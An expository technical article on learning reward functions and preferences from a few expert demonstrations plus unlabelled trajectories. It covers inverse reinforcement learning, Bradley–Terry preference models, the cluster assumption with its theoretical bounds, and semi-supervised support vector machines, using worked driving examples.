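# Learning preferences from unlabelled demonstrations: when the cluster assumption helps and when it misleads

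## Expert demonstrations, unlabelled trajectories and preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they do. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the task as extracting a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. A reward function gives a numerical score to each situation a person can end up in. Good driving, the stock example, is much easier to demonstrate than to specify. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remarked that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down how a driver should weigh following distance against speed, lane choice and pedestrian safety.

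Checked demonstrations are scarce, though, while recordings of driving are plentiful. *Semi-Supervised Apprenticeship Learning* (Valko, Ghavamzadeh and Lazaric, 2012) describes a learner with many recorded drives, only a few of which have been analysed and labelled as expert. The quality of the rest is unknown. Recent datasets are similar. *WOD-E2E* (2025) describes a Waymo dataset of difficult road situations. Expert raters score three possible five-second continuations of a scene from 0 to 10, but Waymo provides those scores only for the validation set, which is 479 of 4,021 driving segments (about 12%) by the count in *NoRD* (2026). The 2,037 training segments include the path the car took but no rating of it.

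The learner has a set of expert trajectories and a set of unlabelled ones. An expert trajectory is a recorded sequence of states, or of states and actions, that is known to come from the expert. An unlabelled trajectory is a recording that comes with no information about its quality or its author's aim. The unlabelled trajectories form the pool, and the good share is the fraction of the pool of expert quality. The good share is usually unknown too.

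### Rewards, policies and feature expectations

The formal setting is a Markov decision process without a reward. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that gives later events less weight. A policy gives, for every state, the probability of taking each action. Following a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory.

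Abbeel and Ng assume that the missing reward has a simple form. Each state s has k known features φ(s), numbers between 0 and 1 that record such things as whether the car is in the right lane or has just hit another car. The reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = w·φ(s). The learner knows the features but not the weights w, whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The value of a policy π is its expected discounted reward, and because the reward is linear the weights come out of the sum:

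E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ) | π] = w · E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) | π] = w · μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, or how much of each feature the policy accumulates on average, with later time steps discounted. These k numbers determine the policy's value for any w.

In an invented example, a road is empty except for one slow car, each drive lasts three moments, γ = 0.9, and the two features are "in the right lane" and "tailgating". The expert drives in the right lane for the first two moments, moves left for the third and never tailgates, so her feature expectations are (1 + 0.9, 0) = (1.9, 0). A second driver stays in the right lane throughout and tailgates for the first two moments, which gives (1 + 0.9 + 0.81, 1 + 0.9) = (2.71, 1.9). If the true weights w are (0.4, −0.6), the expert's drive is worth 0.76 and the tailgater's −0.06. Changing w to (0.8, −0.2) reverses the ranking of the same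 two recordings, with the expert's drive worth 1.52 and the tailgater's 1.79.

### The max-margin method

Abbeel and Ng search for a policy whose feature expectations lie within a small distance ε of the expert's. Their method is a loop:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t.
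3. If t is no larger than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for the reward w·φ(s), add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the same optimisation as fitting a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two sets of points with the widest possible gap. The expert's feature expectations have the label +1, and those of all the generated policies have −1. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the loop as one component learning to distinguish the expert from every strategy tried so far, and another searching for a new strategy that the first classifies as the expert.

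On the example road, the loop starts with the tailgater's policy, and the car can choose its lane and gap freely at each moment. The loop runs as follows.

| Round | Margin t | Weights (right lane, tailgating) | Best policy under those weights | Its feature expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | (−0.39, −0.92) | avoid the right lane, never tailgate | (0, 0) |
| 2 | 1.09 | (0.57, −0.82) | stay in the right lane, never tailgate | (2.71, 0) |
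| 3 | 0 | stop | | |

The first guess is badly wrong. The tailgater spent more time in the right lane than the expert did, so the weights that separate the two most widely penalise the right lane as well as tailgating. The policy these weights produce becomes a counterexample, and the second round reverses the sign of the lane weight. By the third round, the expert's point (1.9, 0) lies on the line between two generated policies, so no weights can separate her from both.

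The method returns a mixture of policies. Before each drive, the car draws one policy from the list, with fixed probabilities, and follows it for the whole drive. Here it would stay in the right lane on about 70% of drives and avoid that lane on the other 30%. This reproduces (1.9, 0) on average, although no single drive resembles the expert's. Valko and colleagues note that many researchers regard the mixture as a drawback. Abbeel and Ng also let a person inspect the list and pick one policy.

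Matching feature expectations is enough because of a short inequality. For the learned policy π̃, the expert's feature expectations μ_E and any admissible weights w,

|w·μ(π̃) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ 1 · ε

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1 form a vector of length at most 1. So the learned policy loses at most ε in value whatever the true weights are, and the learner doesn't need to know them. By the same bound, a policy that matches the expert this closely can also beat her by no more than ε, so it reproduces her flaws. In the example, staying in the right lane without tailgating would be worth 1.08 under the true weights, well above her 0.76.

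All this assumes the expert's feature expectations are known, but in practice the learner estimates them from the expert trajectories it has. Abbeel and Ng prove that m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ) trajectories suffice for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. With 64 features, 95% confidence and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible value, that is about 100,000 trajectories. This is a worst-case figure. In their experiment on a grid of 64 regions, the learner came close to the expert's performance with only a few trajectories, far fewer than methods that copied the expert's actions directly needed. With one or two demonstrations, though, the estimate can be poor, and this is one case where an informative pool might help.

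Their driving simulator shows that an "expert" in this literature is just whoever's preferences the learner takes as its target. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The method imitated all five, judging by qualitative inspection, as there was no true reward to score it against. It gave collisions a weight of −0.08 for the nice style and +0.23 for the nasty one.

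### Demonstrations and comparisons as preferences

A demonstration implicitly expresses a preference. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats each kind of human feedback as a choice from a set of options. A person comparing two trajectories on a screen chooses from an explicit set of two, while a person giving a demonstration chooses from an implicit set of every trajectory she could have produced. If she chooses perfectly, the trajectory she demonstrates has at least as much reward as each alternative. With a linear reward, one comparison cuts the space of possible weights in half, and a demonstration makes many such cuts at once.

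The implicit set is an assumption, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong one can spoil the inference. In the road example, the expert could have kept to the right lane of the empty road for all three moments, or avoided it for all three. If her actual drive was at least as good as both, the lane weight must be exactly zero. But if a lorry had blocked the right lane at the third moment, staying there would have meant tailgating. The same recording would then fit a positive lane weight, provided the weight against tailgating was at least as large.

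Because people also choose imperfectly, Jeon and colleagues give each option a probability proportional to exp(β·R), where R is the trajectory's total reward and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the model approaches the strict constraint.

With two options and β = 1 this becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It gives each item i a positive strength pᵢ and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), turns this into

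P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

so only the difference between the scores matters. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the model to clips of behaviour one or two seconds long. A clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards along it, without discounting, and training adjusts the reward function to make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible. Under the true weights of the example the expert's drive scores 0.8 and the tailgater's 0, so a judge would prefer the expert's 69% of the time. Doubling both weights would raise that to 83%, which means that the scale of a fitted reward partly reflects how consistent the judges were. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a judge answers at random, since people go on making mistakes however obvious the answer. That caps the predicted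 probability at 95%.

The Bradley–Terry model is still the usual basis for reward models, the learned functions that score trajectories or a language model's responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it the canonical implementation, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses the same formula for whole trajectories.

Demonstrations and comparisons suit different stages of learning. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) starts with demonstrations, which give a broad but imprecise idea of the reward weights, and then uses comparisons to resolve the trade-offs that remain ambiguous. However, *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that imitation and preference objectives can conflict when one reward model is trained on both together.

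### What an unlabelled trajectory may be

An unlabelled trajectory is also the result of somebody's choices. The learner just does not know whose, what reward that person was pursuing, or how well. Audiffren, Valko and colleagues (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the possibilities, and each has a natural reading in terms of the reward and the reliability β:

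- Another drive by the expert herself, or by a different expert. The reward is the right one and β is high, so the recording is in effect a free extra demonstration.
- A drive by a near-expert, who wants the same things and achieves them less reliably.
- A drive by someone with a different aim. It may be skilful, with a high β, and still be a poor guide to the expert's weights.
- Noise, such as a faulty recording, which reveals nothing about anyone's reward.

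A competent driver with a different aim is probably the hardest case for a learner that looks for signs of skill, because the driver really is skilled. Such a drive can still be useful. In one of Valko and colleagues' test problems, the expert crosses a bridge to reach place A, and some of the unlabelled trajectories cross the same bridge on the way to place B. These trajectories show the right way over the river, even though they end at the wrong destination.

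Researchers disagree about how to treat this variety. Valko and colleagues base their algorithm, SSIRL, on the cluster assumption that good and bad trajectories form separate groups in some feature space. Audiffren and colleagues, who include Valko and both his coauthors, describe the pool as draws from a population of people with different rewards rather than a mixture of an expert class and a non-expert class.

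### Why labels would not turn the problem into classification

Even if an assessor marked every drive in the pool as expert or non-expert, some of the difficulty would remain. Audiffren and colleagues argue that the task is therefore not semi-supervised classification, which would become ordinary supervised learning once every drive was labelled.

The first round of the example shows that labels alone are not enough to learn a good reward. With both drives labelled, the weights (−0.39, −0.92) separate the expert from the tailgater without error and with the widest possible margin. But a car that plans with these weights avoids the right lane altogether and scores 0 under the true weights, against the expert's 0.76. A reward must rank behaviour that appears in no recording, not just classify the recordings, because the planner in step 4 searches for whatever scores highest. The label "non-expert"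 is also coarse. It covers both a near-expert's slightly clumsy lane change and a deliberate crash, and it does not indicate what the driver was trying to do.

More recordings of the same kind would not determine the reward either. A reward that is constant across all states makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any expert. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, repeat the older observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined. Abbeel and Ng accept this. Their guarantee covers the policy's value under the expert's true reward, and they do not claim to recover that reward. By the same standard, unlabelled trajectories are useful to the extent that they lead to a better policy, and sorting them more accurately into good and bad drives does not guarantee one.

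## When the grouping of the data reveals which behaviour is good

Unlabelled trajectories can improve a policy only if their distribution is related to which of them are good. In semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones, researchers usually rely for this on the cluster assumption that points in the same cluster probably belong to the same class (Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, *Semi-Supervised Learning*, 2006). Here a point is a trajectory described by its features, such as the discounted counts (1.9, 0) and (2.71, 1.9) of the two drives in the road example. The classes are drives of expert quality and all other drives. If the assumption holds, the learner can group the pool first, and then needs only enough labelled drives to find out which groups are good.

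A class may consist of several groups. For example, good motorway drives and good town drives can lie far apart. The cluster assumption fails when good and bad drives are thoroughly mixed within one group.

### Three ways of stating the assumption

Chapelle and colleagues also give an equivalent form of the assumption, that the boundary between classes should run through a region where data are sparse. The two forms are equivalent because a boundary through a dense region would split a group between two classes. In their example of telling handwritten 0s from 1s, a digit on the boundary would be a very elongated zero, which hardly anyone writes. The equivalent for driving is that hardly anyone drives halfway between expert and poor. The semi-supervised support vector machine uses this form directly, with a penalty (the hat loss) on boundaries that pass close to unlabelled points.

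A general argument for the cluster assumption is that people are unlikely to have divided a densely populated continuum into classes. This is persuasive for handwritten digits, which writers try to keep distinct, but much weaker for driving, where skill comes in degrees and an assessor has to pick a cut-off. If many drivers in the pool are middling, there may be no sparse region near that cut-off.

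Rigollet (2007), in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*, made the idea precise enough to prove theorems about. He started from a wording by Matthias Seeger, under which two points should share a label if a path connects them through regions of relatively high density. Labels are partly random, though, and "relatively high" has no fixed meaning. So Rigollet picks a density level λ > 0 and keeps the region where the data are at least that dense:

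Γ(λ) = {x : p(x) ≥ λ}

Here p(x) is the density of trajectories with features x, and η(x) is the probability that such a trajectory is good. The region Γ(λ) consists of one or more connected parts. The assumption is that within each part η(x) is either at least 1/2 everywhere or below 1/2 everywhere. A part where η(x) is at least 1/2 may therefore include some poor trajectories, as long as they aren't the majority at any point in it.

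The user chooses λ. Lowering it enlarges the region and can join parts that were separate, which makes the assumption stronger. Raising it leaves more trajectories outside the region, where the learner has to rely on labelled examples alone. In driving, near-collisions are likely to fall outside the region because they are rare in the data, yet they matter a great deal. Rigollet also requires the parts to lie a minimum distance apart and to have no very thin sections, so that they can be recovered from a finite pool. Two large groups with a thin trail of intermediate drives between them would make this recovery difficult.

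All three versions depend on the features. If the only feature is time spent in the right lane, careful drivers and tailgaters who keep to the same lane look identical and will form a single group, however large the pool is. Adding a feature for tailgating may separate them. But features for the route or the time of day can just as easily group drivers by where they were going instead of how well they drove. Units also matter, because multiplying a feature's values by ten makes differences in it count ten times more in every distance.

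One common version of the manifold assumption is only that high-dimensional data lie close to a lower-dimensional surface. Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, report a result by Lafferty and Wasserman that knowing this surface does not by itself give an advantage over a good supervised learner. Another version adds that labels vary smoothly along the surface, which makes it essentially equivalent to the cluster assumption.

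### How wide the gap has to be

Even if the groups exist, the learner has to be able to find them. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, worked out when an unlabelled pool makes this possible and the labelled examples alone do not. They scale each of the d features to run from 0 to 1 and assume a finite number of groups, with a density that stays above some minimum inside each group and drops abruptly at its edge. The learner predicts a number, such as an assessor's score out of ten, which changes smoothly within a group but may jump from one group to the next. If the groups are separate, γ is the width of the narrowest gap between groups or of the narrowest group, whichever is smaller. If groups overlap, γ is negative, and its size is the width of the narrowest region that the overlapping edges mark out.

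If the gap γ is narrower than the typical distance between neighbouring data points, it looks like any other space between neighbours. In d dimensions, that distance is about n^(−1/d) for n labelled points and m^(−1/d) for m unlabelled points.

The method links two trajectories if a chain of unlabelled ones connects them in short steps, with no abrupt change of density along the way. It predicts a trajectory's score from the labelled examples linked to it. The table gives the results, with the corresponding values of γ for 20 labelled trajectories, 2,000 unlabelled ones and two features. The bounds omit constant and logarithmic factors, and α measures how smooth the score is within a group.

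| Position of the groups | Error with the pool, at most | Error without the pool, at least | Does the pool help? | γ for n = 20, m = 2,000, d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap wider than the labelled spacing | n^(−2α/(2α+d)) | n^(−2α/(2α+d)) | No | above 0.22 |
| Gap between the two spacings | n^(−2α/(2α+d)) | n^(−1/d) | Yes | 0.02 to 0.22 |
| Gap or overlap narrower than the unlabelled spacing | n^(−1/d) | n^(−1/d) | No | −0.02 to 0.02 |
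| Overlap wider than the unlabelled spacing | n^(−2α/(2α+d)) | n^(−1/d) | Yes | below −0.02 |

The error n^(−1/d) comes from the edges of the groups. A learner that can locate an edge only to within the spacing between labelled points assigns a strip of about that width to the wrong group. The other error, n^(−2α/(2α+d)), comes from learning a smooth score inside groups whose edges the learner already knows. With 20 labels, two features and α = 2, the edge error is about 0.22 and the other is about 0.14. With two features and α = 1, the two errors are equal and the unlabelled pool does not help in any row of the table. Singh and colleagues therefore restrict the table to d ≥ 2α/(2α−1), where the edge error is at least as large as the other.

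The pool of unlabelled data helps even when groups overlap. Where two groups with sharp edges overlap, their densities add up, so a learner with enough unlabelled points can detect the jump in density and treat the overlap as a separate region. A learner without the pool averages across the jump, however wide the overlap is. When a gap of fixed width separates the groups, the pool's advantage eventually disappears, because enough labelled points will also reveal the gap.

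The unlabelled pool is much less useful when there are more features. With ten features instead of two, it helps only when the gap is between about 0.47 and 0.74 of a feature's whole range. The ratio of the two spacings is (m/n)^(1/d), so a pool a hundred times larger than the labelled set lets the learner resolve gaps ten times narrower with two features but only 1.6 times narrower with ten. With the 64 features in Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment, the factor is 1.07. A factor of ten with ten features would require 200 billion unlabelled trajectories.

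Even these ranges are optimistic. The lower limit in the theorem includes a factor of (log m)^(2/d), which by itself narrows the two-feature range from 0.02–0.22 to 0.17–0.22. Singh and colleagues also assume that m is far larger than n^(2d), which for 20 labelled trajectories is 160,000 with two features and about 10²⁶ with ten. They need this assumption because a trajectory very close to an edge may be linked to the wrong group. The chance that this happens to at least one labelled trajectory adds about n·m^(−1/d) to the error bound. With two features and a pool of 2,000, this is 0.45, twice the 0.22 for a learner with no pool. The ranges therefore show how the useful gap scales with the amount of data, but they are not a guarantee for a pool of this size.

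If the gap is too small to detect from the pool, their method still does about as well as the best supervised learner, because the fit it uses within each group can handle jumps. However, a longer technical report, *Finite sample analysis of semi-supervised learning* (2008), notes that the method can do worse than a supervised learner if the number of groups grows with the number of labelled examples, because it splits the problem into many pieces with few labels each.

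### How few labels are enough

The potential gain is larger when the label is just "good" or "bad". Castelli and Cover (1995), in *On the exponential value of labeled samples*, treated the pool as a mixture of two distributions, one for each class:

p(x) = a·p(x | good) + (1 − a)·p(x | bad)

where a is the good share. The mixture is identifiable if only one such decomposition produces p(x), as is the case for a mixture of two bell curves. A learner with an unlimited pool can then recover both distributions, and all that remains is to find out which of them is the good one. Chapelle and colleagues summarise the result: the probability of error approaches its minimum exponentially fast in the number of labelled examples.

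The error falls exponentially with the number of labelled drives because, once the learner knows the groups, it can give each one the most common label among the labelled drives inside it. If 80% of the drives in a group are good, this majority vote gives the wrong label with probability 5.8% when the learner has five labelled drives from that group, 1.2% when it has 11, and 0.1% when it has 21. Rigollet proves that the excess error of this method within the dense region is at most 2·exp(−nδ²/2). The constant δ is larger when each group holds a large share of the data and one label clearly dominates in it.

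According to Singh and colleagues, when the gap between groups is too narrow to detect from labelled points alone, about log n labelled examples with a pool of unlabelled data can classify as well as n without one. Ignoring constants, that is about seven labelled examples instead of a thousand. The pool has to grow exponentially with the number of labelled examples. The groups must be roughly recoverable, but the mixture need not be identifiable.

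These results assume that the labelled trajectories are a random sample from the same population as the pool, with good and bad ones in the same proportions. Learning from demonstrations does not quite meet this assumption, because a learner with only expert demonstrations has no trajectories labelled bad. It can mark the groups that contain those demonstrations as good, but a group without any may be bad or may be a kind of good driving that the expert did not show.

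### What a pool is worth without the assumption

Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, asked how much a learner gains from an unlabelled pool if it assumes nothing about how labels relate to the distribution of the data. They assumed the learner knew that distribution perfectly. In their simplest case, drives might be judged on a single feature, such as time spent tailgating, and be good below an unknown threshold and bad above it. A supervised learner needs at most ln(1/δ)/ε labelled examples to bring its error below ε with probability 1 − δ. A learner that knows the distribution needs roughly half as many when δ is very small. For an error of 5% and 95% confidence, their formulas show that 60 labelled drives are sufficient for the supervised learner and 37 for the learner that knows the distribution.

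The saving comes from a better guess about where the threshold lies. A learner that knows the distribution can take the unlabelled drives between the last good example and the first bad one, and put the threshold where half of them fall on each side.

A threshold is exactly as hard to learn when the data form two obvious groups as when they form none. Ben-David and colleagues prove this by stretching the dense parts of the axis and compressing the sparse ones, which turns any smooth distribution into a uniform one while a threshold remains a threshold. The same argument shows how much the cluster assumption depends on the choice of features. If the learner replaces each drive's tailgating time with its percentile in the pool, two clear peaks flatten into a uniform distribution.

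With noisy labels, and with classes made up of several intervals, the gain is again at most a constant factor. Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that this holds for every class of boundaries and every distribution. Mey and Loog report that it holds in some settings but not in general. *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* (Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues, 2019) cites later work by Darnstädt and colleagues showing that, for noise-free labels, the saving is still at most a factor that grows with the complexity of the class of boundaries and the logarithm of 1/ε.

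Ben-David and colleagues are sceptical even about Rigollet's version of the cluster assumption. They argue that with k groups in d dimensions, an unlabelled pool reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of at most about d. A supervised learner could search all the ways to divide the space into k cells, each containing the points nearest to one of k centres, and this takes roughly d times as many labels as voting within k known groups. But in 64 dimensions the factor could be about 64, which is large when demonstrations are expensive. The argument also doesn't cover a central group with a ring around it, because two such cells cannot separate them.

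### Two clean groups with the boundary in the wrong place

A learner can also do worse by trusting the cluster assumption. Ben-David and colleagues give three examples in which each class forms a single group with one density peak, yet the point where the data are sparsest is a bad place for the boundary.

Suppose that half of the drives in the pool are good. Good drives follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on some feature, and bad drives follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. By symmetry, the best threshold is 1, which misclassifies 16% of all drives. However, the curves are so close together that their sum has a single peak at 1, so the best threshold is at the densest point in the pool. A learner that favours thresholds where data is sparse would move the threshold into one of the tails, unless it had enough labelled examples to prevent this. Nearly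 every drive would then get the same label, and the error would be close to 50%.

If the bad drives have mean 4 and standard deviation 2 instead, the pool has two peaks with a dip between them. This is plausible for driving, since experts may resemble one another more than poor drivers do. The best threshold is where the two curves cross, at about 1.66, but the sparsest point between the peaks is at about 2.36.

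| Threshold | Good drives rejected | Bad drives accepted | All drives misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.66 (best) | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| 2.36 (sparsest) | 0.9% | 20.6% | 10.7% |

Ben-David and colleagues give the errors as about 0.17 and 0.21. These appear to be the sums of the error rates for the two classes, so with equal numbers of good and bad drives, the share of all drives misclassified would be half as large. By either measure, the sparsest point leads to about a quarter more mistakes. The learner also rejects fewer good drives and accepts far more bad ones. A policy that imitates the accepted drives would then copy the bad ones too.

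Whether there is a dip depends on the share of drives that are good. With the same two curves, when fewer than about 16% of the drives are good, their peak disappears into the slope of the larger one and the pooled distribution has a single peak. When 10% are good, the best threshold is about 0.43, but the distribution has no dip or other feature there to identify it.

In the third example, placing the threshold at the sparsest point doubles the error compared with placing it in the middle of the overlap. The density of good drives falls to zero in a straight line, while the density of bad drives rises slightly less steeply, so the total density is lowest at the far end of the overlap, where the good drives end. If the overlap has width w and both slopes are close to 1, a threshold in the middle leaves two triangles of area w²/8 each on the wrong side, or w²/4 in total. A threshold at the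 far end leaves one triangle of area w²/2.

If a learner uses the unlabelled pool to rule out boundaries before it looks at any labels, and the best boundary is among them, no number of labelled drives will bring it back. A learner that ignored the pool would find that boundary with a modest number of labelled drives. Mey and Loog describe a related result by Krijthe and Loog, which shows that for a broad family of classifiers, some labelling of the pool always makes the semi-supervised version do worse on the pool than the supervised one.

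### Why these results are compatible

The theorems appear to conflict mostly because their assumptions differ. Singh and colleagues assume a link between groups and labels and measure the gain from it. Ben-David and colleagues prove bounds for learners that assume no such link, so the true threshold may lie in the middle of a group.

The bell curves are harder to explain, because each class does form one group. But they don't satisfy the formal versions of the assumption. The overlapping groups of Singh and colleagues have sharp edges where the density jumps, whereas bell curves fade out gradually. Rigollet's definition also fails for them. In the first example, any density level low enough to leave a region leaves one that includes the point 1, where the better label changes. In the second, the pool is slightly denser at the best threshold (0.1006) than at the peak of the bad group (0.0998).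 Any density level low enough to include the bad drives around that peak therefore also includes the threshold, in the same connected region as most of the good drives.

A pool with two peaks is thus weaker evidence than it looks. The theorems assume that the better label does not change within a dense region, and the unlabelled trajectories alone cannot confirm that. Ben-David and colleagues complain that the common versions of this assumption come with no reliable way to check whether they hold.

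Göpfert and colleagues also object to how earlier papers measured the gains. Castelli and Cover give the learner the exact distribution, which no finite pool can provide. In Singh and colleagues' table, a gap is useful when it lies between two spacings, both of which shrink as the data grow. The set of problems therefore changes with the sample size, and always consists of those a learner can solve with the pool but not with the labels alone. Only an overlap of at least some fixed width gives a faster rate on a fixed set of problems, and it does so because an overlap that wide is easy to find.

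They also prove that if no number of labelled examples is enough to learn something, adding a finite pool of unlabelled ones will not help, even if the pool grows with the labelled set. The proof is that a supervised learner could always erase some of its labels and treat those examples as the pool. When the supervised error shrinks as a power of the number of labels, a pool that grows only in proportion to the labelled set cannot improve the rate, so a hundred unlabelled drives for every labelled one can reduce the error by at most a constant factor.

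Göpfert and colleagues constructed problems that avoid these objections. In a driving version of one, drivers choose between two manoeuvres, and an assessor approves of each with probability equal to the fraction of drivers who choose it. The more common manoeuvre is therefore always the right one, and the learner can ignore the labels and pick whichever appears more often. When the split is close to even, it may well pick the wrong one, but the assessor approves of both almost equally often, so the mistake adds little error. With ℓ labelled and u unlabelled drives, the error is at most about 1/√(ℓ+u), against 1/√ℓ for a supervised learner. For 20 labelled and 400 unlabelled drives, that is 0.05 instead of 0.22, ignoring constants. If a mistake added the same error however even the split was, no pool size would be enough for every case.

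They combine this problem with an ordinary one and get an error that falls as 1/ℓ instead of 1/√ℓ, but no faster than that, however large the pool is. They call their examples artificial and leave open whether such conditions arise naturally. They also rely on a strong link, since the same learner would reliably pick the worse manoeuvre if most drivers in the pool chose it.

A link between the grouping and the labels may be more plausible for some kinds of label than for others. Mey and Loog describe an argument by Schölkopf and colleagues about cause and effect. Learning more about the distribution of the features can change the best prediction of the label from them if the label causes the features, but not if the features cause the label. An expert's skill causes her trajectory, so a pool may well contain information about which recordings come from experts. But the trajectory causes an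 assessor's rating, so further unrated trajectories carry no information about the assessor's standards. On this argument, unlabelled data should be more useful for recognising experts than for predicting ratings or comparisons. The argument concerns only the rule that connects features to labels, however. A pool can still help a little by showing which trajectories are common, as in the threshold problem, where it reduced the number of labels needed by up to half.

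## Fitting a semi-supervised support vector machine

Fitting a semi-supervised support vector machine means looking for a boundary that classifies the labelled trajectories correctly and lies far from the unlabelled ones. The method extends the ordinary support vector machine, which gives each point x a score f(x) = w·x + b and predicts "good" if the score is positive and "bad" if it is negative, so the boundary is where the score is zero. The margin is the region around the boundary where the score is between −1 and +1. It is 2/‖w‖ wide, so smaller weights give a wider margin.

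With a label y of +1 for good and −1 for bad, a labelled point adds a hinge loss of

max(1 − y·f(x), 0)

The hinge loss is zero for a point on the correct side of the boundary and outside the margin. Inside the margin it rises linearly, reaching 1 on the boundary and continuing to rise on the wrong side. An ordinary support vector machine minimises the sum of the hinge losses plus a penalty on ‖w‖². This allows a few margin violations in exchange for a wider margin.

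### The hat loss

An unlabelled point has no y to put into the hinge loss. Bennett and Demiriz, in *Semi-Supervised Support Vector Machines*, therefore work out the loss under both labels and count the smaller one. The smaller loss always belongs to the label that matches the sign of the score, so the rule simplifies to

max(1 − |f(x)|, 0)

This is called the hat loss because of its shape. It peaks at 1 on the boundary and falls to zero at both edges of the margin, so a drive in the pool has zero loss if it lies outside the margin on either side.

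Valko and colleagues write the full objective as

min Σ_labelled max(1 − yᵢf(xᵢ), 0) + γl‖w‖² + γu Σ_unlabelled max(1 − |f(xᵤ)|, 0)

Their general formula also has |f(x)| in the hinge loss, apparently a misprint, since their later formulas use the plain score. The weight γl sets how much a wide margin counts, and γu sets how much each unlabelled trajectory counts. Setting γu to zero gives the ordinary support vector machine. Chapelle, Sindhwani and Keerthi (2008), in *Optimization Techniques for Semi-Supervised Support Vector Machines*, use an equivalent form with ½‖w‖² and weights C and C* on the sums of labelled and unlabelled losses, so that C = 1/(2γl) and C* = γu/(2γl). They describe C as confidence in the labels and C* as confidence in the cluster assumption. They also square the losses, which doesn't affect the argument.

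### A worked example

Suppose each drive has a single feature, an invented smoothness score. One drive that scored 0 is labelled "bad" and one that scored 4 is labelled "good". Eight unlabelled drives scored 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3.8, 4.2 and 4.5. The widest gap between neighbouring scores is between 2.5 and 3.8.

Three possible boundaries all satisfy both labels with no hinge loss:

| Boundary at | f(x) | Margin | Hat loss of the pool | Squared norm |
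|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (x − 2)/2 | 0 to 4 | 3.35 | 0.25 |
| 3 | x − 3 | 2 to 4 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 3.15 | (x − 3.15)/0.65 | 2.5 to 3.8 | 0 | 2.37 |

An ordinary support vector machine chooses the boundary at 2, halfway between the labelled drives. Six of the eight unlabelled drives lie inside its margin, including one exactly on the boundary. The boundary at 3.15 has an empty but much narrower margin. Its objective value is 2.37γl, against 0.25γl + 3.35γu for the boundary at 2, so it is lower when γu/γl exceeds about 0.63. The boundary at 3, a compromise between the two, has a lower objective value than either when the ratio is between about 0.28 and 1.95. It gives every drive in the pool the same label as the boundary at 3.15 does, so even a fairly small γu is enough to change the labels from those the ordinary machine gives.

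If the drives really form two groups, one rough and one smooth, the change is an improvement. The drives at 2 and 2.5 belong with the rough ones, which two labels alone could not have shown. But suppose an assessor would accept any drive that scores 2 or more. The boundary at 2 then classifies all eight drives correctly (counting a drive on the boundary as good), while the boundary in the gap rejects two good drives, a quarter of the pool. Every number in the table stays the same, because the objective doesn't include the assessor's standard. A better optimiser therefore can't help, and a larger γu only increases the penalty for moving the boundary out of the gap.

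### Why the problem is not convex

A function is convex if its value halfway between any two points is never above the average of its values at those points. The hat loss is not convex, because it is 0 at scores of −1 and +1 but 1 at the score halfway between them. With a convex objective, a program that keeps moving downhill ends up at the best solution, but with the hat loss it may stop at a worse one.

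In the example, suppose the margin stays 1.3 wide and only the boundary moves along the axis. The hat loss of the pool is 1.23 when the boundary is at 1.75, between two drives. It rises to 1.46 if the boundary moves left to 1.5 or right to 2, because the boundary then runs through a drive. A program that starts at 1.75 and accepts only moves that lower the loss will therefore stay there, although the loss at 3.15 is zero.

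We can also see the difficulty by treating the missing labels as unknowns. Once every drive in the pool has a label, we only need to fit an ordinary support vector machine, which is easy. The hard part is choosing the labels. Eight drives allow 256 labellings, a hundred allow about 10³⁰, and no known algorithm finds the best labelling efficiently in general.

### Joachims's transductive procedure

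Thorsten Joachims published a practical method in 1999, and his program SVMlight made it widely available. Valko and colleagues used the same program inside SSIRL. He called the method transductive because its purpose was to label a particular set of points, though the boundary it finds can also classify new ones. In his chapter of the textbook that Chapelle and colleagues edited, he describes it as a local search over labels. The 2008 review gives the steps:

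1. Fit an ordinary support vector machine to the labelled examples and use it to score the pool. Mark a fixed share r of the pool, the drives with the highest scores, as good and the rest as bad.
2. Refit the machine to the real and the provisional labels together, giving the pool a tiny weight (one hundred-thousandth of its final value).
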